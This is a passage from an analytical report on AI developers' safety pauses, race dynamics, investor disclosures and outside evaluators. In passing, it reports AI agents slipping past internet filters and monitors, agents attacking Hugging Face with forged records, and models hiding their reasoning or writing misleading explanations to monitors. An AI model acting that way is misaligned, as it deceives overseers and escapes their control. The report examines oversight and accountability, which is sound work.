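of that lead if the rival keeps working at the same speed. The developer is then seven weeks ahead instead of 13. A company with a lead of only four weeks would end up two weeks behind. Against the Chinese developers, whom Amodei puts six to 12 months behind, the same delay costs between 12% and 23% of the lead.

The pause probably sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because smaller research continues. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged this research will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it. For instance, if small experiments find a better way to prepare the training data, the big run will start later but go better. If such findings recovered two of the six weeks, the net loss would be four weeks, or 31% of a three-month lead.

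A pause also shrinks a company's lead by less if its rivals pause too. If the closest rival loses 11 days over the same period, as OpenAI did in September, a six-week delay shrinks the lead by 31 days instead of 42. A company that already has a strong product on sale can wait more easily. thezvi argued in September that Anthropic could hold back its next large models because Claude Opus 5.5 was already ahead.

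Doing smaller research during a pause reduces the company's losses but also speeds up AI progress, so a six-week pause delays frontier AI by less than six weeks. This matters a great deal if the pause is meant to give society more time, but hardly at all if it is meant to let staff finish particular security work, because they still get their six weeks. Still, a company will pause more readily when it loses less by doing so, and several pauses with small losses may do more good than one with large losses that no executive approves.

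The 14-day wait is much cheaper than it sounds, because researchers can carry on with the older model. Suppose a new model would make their work 25% faster. In 14 days with the old one they do what would have taken them

14 ÷ 1.25 = 11.2 days

with the new one, so the wait costs 2.8 days of progress. If the new model would double their speed, the same wait costs seven days. The cost thus rises as AI becomes better at improving AI, which is what one would want from a brake on recursive self-improvement.

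A 14-day wait is still a weak limit, since it would allow up to 26 generations of models a year if training took no time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, which would allow four to six. If a model sped up research by 25%, each of these longer waits would delay research by 12 to 18 days. Anthropic says that it may lengthen its own wait over time. The Straits Times article also reports that METR had found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so the speed-up is already a practical concern.

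OpenAI has published no comparable estimate of its own costs. It says its new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it later wrote that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost". Both statements are plausible, but a company that wants credit for a pause, or wants its rivals to face the same rules, has a reason to exaggerate how much it lost.

### Four tests for judging a pause

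An outsider can better judge a pause by asking whether the plan was known beforehand, what exactly stopped, what the developer must show before restarting, and whether anyone outside the company can confirm it.

The question about prior plans matters because a company can describe almost any gap in its schedule as caution after the fact. That is much harder if it said months earlier which event would stop which work. The exact scope matters because "training" can mean pretraining, reinforcement learning or a single run. A restart condition keeps the company from resuming merely out of impatience. Outside confirmation matters because the company's account may be wrong.

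OpenAI's September pause does moderately well. Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a general commitment to slow or stop developing systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, but it had not specified what kind of escape would stop all frontier training. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards only as "Research Categories", for which the company was still working out the dangers and the tests. The framework's High and Critical levels cover other abilities, so an agent that slipped past an internet filter crossed no published threshold, and executives had to decide what to do at the time.

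OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and letting them use tools. It did not name these models, but said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of them.

The restart condition was weak when OpenAI announced it, because the company could be "confident" without any particular result. The later account was much more useful. According to The Tribune, the agents that tested OpenAI's defences had reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There could still be a harder route that a very persistent agent might find. OpenAI also barred internet access for frontier-model training, which is more reassuring because an outsider with access to the company's systems could check it.

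Outside confirmation was the weakest part. By its own count, OpenAI announced the pause five days after it began. It announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, so nobody outside the company could have objected beforehand.

Anthropic's pretraining delay does worse on most of the tests, even though the decision behind it may have been better. Amodei disclosed the delay on 30 November, on or after the original start date, and outsiders had not seen the original schedule. They know roughly what stopped, which was the pretraining of one unnamed model. To restart, Anthropic must be satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, and it promises a longer delay if it isn't. But it hasn't published a measure of satisfactory progress, and its count of fixed security issues can't serve as one.

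### Could the delay be an ordinary gap?

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter called Archimedes asked whether it could be "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Amodei would then be presenting a normal part of the production cycle as a sacrifice. The chips would be busy either way, so even measuring the electricity use of Anthropic's data centres might not reveal a difference.

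Jacob Young replied that an employee would probably expose a false statement this public and serious. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since 19 November, and misleading them could bring lawsuits. These are good reasons to doubt that Amodei invented the delay, but weaker reasons to doubt that he exaggerated it, because an employee may not risk a career over whether the run would have started in mid-November or a few weeks later.

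Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that the delay is only one of several costly steps, including moving many researchers from capability work to safety. These transfers make it more likely that Anthropic is serious, because they would be expensive to fake. But a company could move staff to safety work without postponing a training run, so the transfers don't confirm the six-week delay.

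Internal records could settle the matter. An outsider would need to see a training schedule written before the decision, the computing power set aside for the run, and what those chips were used for instead. METR, which agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, may be able to check these records if its access extends to them. If Anthropic postpones the run again in January and names the unfinished security work, the ordinary-gap explanation will become much less likely. If the run starts on time, outsiders will need to know what standard the company met and whether it could have decided not to proceed.

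## Keeping safety commitments under commercial competition

If a company delays a model, rivals may overtake it. That risk also affects how long the company tests a model, which customers it turns away, and whether it keeps promises it made when its lead was larger.

### How competition reaches safety decisions

The most direct pressure comes from sales, because many customers can quickly switch to another company's model. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $16.8 billion, but Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this was not good growth. He blames several Claude models that people disliked, the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and the data-retention rules that came with Fable. If he is right about the rules, a measure against misuse slowed Anthropic's growth.

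A rough calculation shows what a delay might cost. Suppose all of that growth came from new models, and a pause makes every later model six weeks late. At a growth rate of 45% in 13 weeks, revenue at any later date would be

1.45^(−6/13) ≈ 0.84

of what it would have been, or about 16% lower. The loss would be smaller if existing models kept attracting customers, and larger if customers who left for a rival never came back.

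Many of Anthropic's costs continue during a delay. The company has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $4.3 billion over six weeks. The chips can do other work in the meantime, and Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it can afford to wait, though a smaller developer with similar contracts might not be able to.

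Investors add to the pressure because they pay for expected growth. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. To profit from that spending, the leading developers have to outpace their competitors and keep customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models. Recruitment can add pressure too, since a researcher whose training run is on hold may prefer a company where chips are available.

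The newest pressure comes from using AI to build AI, because a company that keeps its strongest model from its own researchers slows its own progress. According to TechTrenches, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had recently sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI. Withholding a model only from customers avoids this slowdown, so competition may push companies to use models internally that they consider too dangerous to sell.

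### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. An unsafe AI causes a disaster for everyone.

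A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *e*, provided the AI is safe, so the expected gain is *e* × *s* × *x*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *x*, which costs it *x*/*n* on average. Teams have no reason to change their safety level when the gain equals the cost:

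e × s ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n

s = μ ÷ (n × e)

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses full safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, *s* falls to 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%.

If each team knows its own capability *c* but not the others', it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *e*). If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader has to worry only about the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety below the leader's by more than the gap between their capabilities. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as that gap divided by *e* without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake.

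The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1. The last column is for a leader that is as careful as it can be without losing its lead.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, the risk rises with more teams and greater enmity between them. It falls as μ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, increases. With μ = 2, two hostile teams that know nothing about either team's capability would choose full safety.

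Armstrong and his colleagues also conclude that information increases the danger, because a team that learns it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and stronger teams expect this and cut theirs too. But today's developers already know roughly how good their own models are, so the last two columns are more relevant. They show that learning about rivals makes no difference at full enmity and lowers the risk at half enmity.

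### Which assumptions fit today's industry

The small gaps between companies fit the model well. If the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, leads of a few months leave little room for caution. Enmity between some competitors also seems high. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the writer Jasmine Sun's impression that he thinks survival depends on his company building superintelligence before "less responsible" competitors do. An executive who believes this can justify taking almost any risk that is smaller than the one he expects from his rivals.

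The assumption of a single winner fits less well, since several companies sell similar models and all earn money. OpenAI says it wants an industry where many companies can succeed. But recursive self-improvement could make a small lead permanent, and companies that believe it will may act on that belief even if they are wrong. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic makes such self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

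In the model, safety always reduces speed. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei has argued the opposite about ordinary products, telling Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. His argument is plausible for an office assistant that follows instructions, but much less so for a six-week delay that customers never asked for.

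The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, a company in fourth place could cause one, and the accidents of 2026 happened in tests and training, before any company had won the race. Adding teams is therefore probably more dangerous than the formula implies.

Finally, the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model choose their safety level once, while real companies choose again with every AI system and can respond to what the others did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating can be in their interest, because each can stop if the other cheats, but they have to be able to detect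 cheating. The information in the model is only about capability, so the warning about information doesn't apply to evidence that a rival is keeping its safety promises.

### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because it expects the others to. He thinks a responsible company can counteract this by starting a race to the top. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and have to match its safety practices or lose recruits who care about safety. Its published risk analyses also help the public oversee the industry. He stresses that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

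He also admits to "a real tension", because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy despite many mistakes.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to "the top", and that it draws others into both. He believes the industry's best practices are still far from adequate, so he considers improving them poor compensation for reaching superintelligence sooner. Amodei concedes that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and Mowshowitz argues from this that Anthropic could keep much of the benefit from second place while accelerating the field less.

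Mowshowitz likes the recruitment effect but worries that it could mislead companies. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice they think it values, leading the company they turned down to overestimate how many people care about it. That might still be useful, since an executive who overestimates the demand for safety will provide more of it. But this benefit would disappear if the practice became expensive and the executive checked how many people cared.

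### What happened to practices and promises

Amodei can point to safety frameworks as a good example. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with a framework in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Governments were also asking for such policies, notably at summits in Britain and South Korea, so Anthropic's example can't fully explain why the other companies adopted them.

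Competition can spread a safety practice but also limit how fully companies carry it out. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026 without waiting for rivals, and OpenAI made the same commitment soon afterwards. The White House accord that six technology companies signed later that month recommended similar steps. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's commitment excellent but finds that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because each has intellectual property to protect.

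Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, but version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, made that promise conditional. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), by the blogger eido-askayo, the policy also warns that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible without collective action.

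The change is defensible, because if the most careful developer stops while the others continue, a less careful one takes the lead and the world may be no safer. But a company needs a binding promise most when the race is close, which is when the new condition releases Anthropic. The leading team in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model behaves similarly and becomes less cautious as its lead shrinks. The new condition also makes the promise depend on Anthropic's estimate of its own lead, which outsiders can't easily check.

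OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals has a similar weakness. It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if it announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally dangerous model whose filters stop 70%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 75% and still be more protective than the rival. The duty to announce the change is the better protection, since staff, customers and journalists could then object.

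Testing time has apparently fallen too. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of its later model o3 had less than a week. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation does speed up question sets, but it doesn't help much with tasks that take an agent days. Apollo Research similarly had only three days to test Astra in 2026.

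Releases during OpenAI's September pause show that one company's restraint has little effect on the others in the short run, and that OpenAI couldn't count on them to wait. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days later, before OpenAI had told the public, so it can't have been ignoring a request to slow down. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, five days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Google restricted access at first, and after Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, Mowshowitz described the model as still in its evaluation period. Both companies must have prepared these models long before the pause, so the dates don't show that either sped up to exploit it.

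Based on this record, rivals copied practices that did little to reduce their lead. Anthropic put conditions on the promise that could have made it lose its own lead. Amodei's strategy seems to work best for documents, tests and outside access. Pauses that set companies back did happen in 2026, but most followed an accident, and there is little sign that one company's pause caused another's.

### What Anthropic told its investors

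Anthropic's prospectus had to both persuade people to buy shares and warn them of anything that could reduce the shares' value. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors take up 93 of the document's 335 pages. One risk is that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

Anthropic's prospectus warns that safety measures may slow the company's progress against competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This disclosure will make it harder for investors who later sue over a costly delay to claim they weren't warned. An earlier draft also called safety work "resource-intensive" with unclear returns, but gave no spending figure, as Hindustan Times' *Selling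 shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to care about its rivals' safety as well as its own. The document warns that a serious incident involving any developer's model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic too. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* also reports the company's warning that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar measures.

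Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, because Anthropic wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. That reading seems to conflict with another passage, in which Anthropic says it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft.

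TechTrenches treats the delay disclosed to investors in October as the same one that Amodei announced on 30 November. In its account, the delay was first disclosed to investors as a risk and later presented to the public as leadership. If the two delays are the same, the October disclosure helps Anthropic's case because it came before the planned start in November, but it gave neither the original date nor the new one.

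### How the shares moved

Anthropic's shares rose on the day of Amodei's announcement, but press reports of the gain vary widely because the price kept changing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports a rise of roughly 7% when the market opened. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* cites a *Financial Times* figure of 8%, to $99. The shares closed at $106.45, up $14.57 or 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

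Monday's rise in Anthropic's shares doesn't show that investors reward caution, because other events that day could also have caused it. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German investor report, lists rumours of strong November revenue, news about an upcoming Anthropic announcement on encryption, and the shares' entry into global MSCI indexes at the close, which forces funds that track those indexes to buy. The delay was also partly known already, since the prospectus had mentioned one in October. The shares fell by about 2% on 1 December, and *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another investor report, concludes that no outsider can say what caused Monday's rise.

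The price movement is therefore weak evidence that investors like safety, but somewhat better evidence that they didn't regard the six-week delay as a disaster. The one clear test so far doesn't support executives' frequent defense of rushed launches, that the market would punish a delay. Investors could still react badly to a longer delay, or to one that let a rival take Anthropic's customers.

### Pressure from staff

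Developers also depend on a small number of researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. Pay packages for the most sought-after have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that an OpenAI investor thinks chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

OpenAI's staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. But OpenAI attributes its policy positions mainly to what it sees in its own technology, and political pressure was also growing, so the staff may have had less influence than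 they claim.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (24 November 2026), Mills cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest internal models. The sources said that in tests, some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, some wanted to keep the models internal, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

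OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It is right about internal models, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face included unreleased ones. The article relies on anonymous sources and gives no test results, so it shows that many insiders are worried but not how dangerous the models are. Still, two dozen people described similar debates, so their accounts are harder to dismiss than a single disgruntled employee's would be.

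More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition for pacing frontier AI development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. Amodei published his first essay on pacing soon afterwards. The timing suggests that Coxon had some effect, though Amodei cites the Hugging Face attack and the speed of progress as his reasons.

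Resignations can also weaken this pressure, because they leave fewer worried researchers at the company to object. Owning shares may complicate employees' choices. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Someone that rich can afford to resign on principle, but until they sell, they also stand to lose a great deal if the company slows down and its shares fall.

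### What a company can do alone

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the public good. This gives them legal room to delay a product but doesn't oblige them to choose safety in any particular case. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake, and not the people a model might harm, can sue to enforce this duty. OpenAI's business has had the same legal form since 2025, and that form didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

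Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust goes further, since it can appoint four of the seven directors. NPR reports that the founders effectively control the other three seats. The founders can also dissolve the trust if all seven of them agree and a majority of voting shareholders approves. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over, say, delaying a model for extra tests. A single founder who sided with the trustees could stop the others from dissolving the trust.

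Anthropic's governance structure does more to protect the founders' judgment from investors than to protect the public from the founders. According to Mowshowitz, the founders share one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares Anthropic sells. Outside investors therefore can't easily replace Amodei for postponing a model. But if the founders themselves want to go faster, only the trust can stop them, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute points out that it has no authority over day-to-day decisions. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports a former employee's view that the trust has no meaningful power.

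A company can also make its promises conditional on what others do. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, describes a scheme in which a developer pauses certain work if its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are told and pause related work, and everyone resumes only after meeting safety thresholds. One version is voluntary and relies on public pressure. Its weakness is that each company has to trust the others to report failures and stop. OpenAI complains of this problem, saying it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

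Conditions can also make a promise empty. TechTrenches says that Anthropic's June offer to slow down if every rival did the same "never has to be kept", because one rival will always refuse. A more useful promise would start with an unconditional commitment. For example, a developer with a 13-week lead could commit to waiting two weeks after every frontier model, giving up at most 15% of its lead, and six more weeks if its closest rival accepted the same terms and an outside evaluator confirmed it. The first two weeks would show that the developer was serious, and the other six would not reduce its lead over that rival. Its lead over everyone else would still shrink, so the promise works best when one rival is much closer than the rest.

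Protecting staff who report danger costs a developer less than any pause. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares under the company's exit agreements if they criticised it. OpenAI then dropped the restriction. A developer can go further by promising in writing that staff may take safety concerns to the board or to an embedded evaluator without a manager's approval, and that raising them won't affect their pay or shares.

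Such a rule must also specify what staff may not disclose, because a leaked security flaw or model file could cause harm. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and said they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. That may be true, but without a published rule and someone independent to apply it, colleagues with a safety concern can't tell whether they could be fired for raising it.

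## Letting outsiders check the work

Employees can see whether a developer keeps its safety promises, but most other people depend on what it publishes. The developer chooses the tests, holds the records and earns more if the results look good. Its reports may still be accurate, but readers need evidence from another source to tell whether they are.

Even honest staff can end up with a misleading result. Developers test many versions of a model during training and use the scores to decide what to change next. Suppose a version with a serious fault has a 10% chance of passing the company's tests anyway. If staff try 20 faulty versions, and their chances of passing are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

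1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88%. The company may then release that version in good faith. An outsider who reruns the same tests will probably see the same pass, whereas a new test with the same 10% error rate has a 90% chance of exposing the fault. OpenAI gave a similar reason for using outside assessors in November 2025, when it wrote that they help protect against "self-confirmation".

### Four kinds of check

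| Check | What the checker sees | What the checker can do | What the checker can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading published reports | Whatever the developer chose to publish | Compare it with earlier promises and other sources | Anything the developer left out |
| Testing a model before release | A finished or nearly finished model | Run new tests | Problems in training and internal use |
| Auditing a policy | Dated test results, approvals and logs | Compare what staff did with what the policy required | Dangers the policy doesn't cover |
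| Working inside as an embedded evaluator | Models in training, internal tools, staff | Follow up leads and ask why something happened | Whatever the developer puts off limits |

Readers of published reports can compare how much companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic one point for disclosing how it acquires training data, while the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, also from CRFM, gives OpenAI none. Anthropic had described its web crawler and listed sources such as paid contractors and consenting users, while OpenAI's description was vaguer. Because the scores measure disclosure, the two companies may still collect data in much the same way.

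Outsiders who test a model before release don't have to rely on the developer's results, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that they often get limited access, limited information and little time. Suppose a tester has three days and can run 50 copies of an agent at once on a six-hour task. That allows 600 runs. Even if none of them fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%, by the 3 ÷ *n* rule. A month of testing without a failure would lower that limit to 0.05%. The version of the model matters too, because a tester who gets only the customers' version, with its filters on, learns little about what a thief could do with the weights.

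An auditor might find that a company's policy required tests of the biology filters before launch, but that staff finished them four days after launch, according to the log. An audit could also have caught Anthropic's contractor conversations, which ran for almost a year without bioweapon classifiers, if the company's policy required them there. But a company can easily pass an audit if its policy requires very little.

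Some reviews combine these kinds of check. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees, which gave it much more information than a reader gets. An embedded evaluator can also look for problems that the report's writers didn't think to mention.

### Grading companies on their documents

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in frontier AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, an outside assessment of AI developers. A panel of experts grades each company on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. xAI and Meta got a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. No company scored above a D on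 existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic came first again in December 2025, still with a C+.

The panel works from public documents and a questionnaire that companies fill in themselves. In its answers, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British AI safety institutes as outside testers. Panel members can compare that answer with the testers' reports, but they have much less evidence to check when a company doesn't name its testers.

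The main objection to such an index is that it rewards documents over practice. A company can improve its grade by publishing a policy to protect whistleblowers before any employee has had to rely on it. Documents are easy to tailor to whoever reads them. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game, and points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with a California law that is separate from its own scaling policy.

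The accidents of 2026 support the objection, since the two companies with the highest grades both had models that broke into other organisations' systems. The grades still have some value, though. Anthropic found its cases by searching its old test runs, and a company that never searches its records will have fewer accidents to report. The index is good at identifying companies that publish almost nothing, but much less useful for choosing between two that publish a lot.

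### METR's six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They had only two days on site at first, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Even if all three had read for eight hours a day for six days and interviewed no one, they would have had less than seven minutes for each of their roughly 1,300 records. That helps explain why they relied so heavily on AI tools they didn't fully trust.

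The investigation was still worth having because METR published an account of the agents' motives that differed from OpenAI's and reported forged records that OpenAI might have had reason to play down. But OpenAI invited the investigators after the damage was done, and they studied one incident. They were not there to check whether the company followed its safety policy the rest of the time.

### What the companies promised and delivered

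Embedded evaluators are supposed to fill that gap. In September 2026, Amodei promised a team of them "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Altman soon promised employee-like access at OpenAI too.

Anthropic reported on 15 October that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that, except for a few categories of information, Anthropic staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

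Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will assess the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

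The assessors have published some of their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

| Evaluator | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; internal systems; conversations with staff | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; redactions in narrow categories |
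| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; training data, results and monitoring records | Agreed questions, models and periods; only approved staff; redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected alignment tests | No published results about internal-only models; redactions of non-public information |
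| METR at OpenAI | Model versions and records from one training run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |

Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise than OpenAI has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the Slack messages in which staff discuss their work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, published in his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list.

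OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both companies worry evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. Anthropic adds that some details of its safety work could help people misuse a model.

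These are good reasons to hide a model's architecture or a working method for defeating a filter, but weaker ones for OpenAI to choose which employees an evaluator may meet, because the person with the most to say about a problem may be left out. Anthropic has similar secrets and rivals, but lets METR talk to staff much more freely. OpenAI could reasonably want to begin with short trials, but inexperience will no longer explain these limits if they also apply to the broader assessment Transluce expects in early 2027.

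### Who pays the evaluators

METR doesn't accept payment for assessing a developer's risks, though companies give it free access to their models. Transluce isn't charging OpenAI for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Anthropic, by contrast, will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for embedded evaluation by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do the work well, but a harsh report could damage a partnership worth far more to it than the evaluation.

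Evaluators who refuse payment avoid that conflict but depend on donations. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says the problem is money, "as always", because nobody has found a viable business model for this work.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. American national banks pay fees that fund their regulator, but they can't choose or dismiss their examiners. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who enter its offices. Changing who pays would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the developer could still replace an evaluator it disliked.

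### Publishing a bad finding

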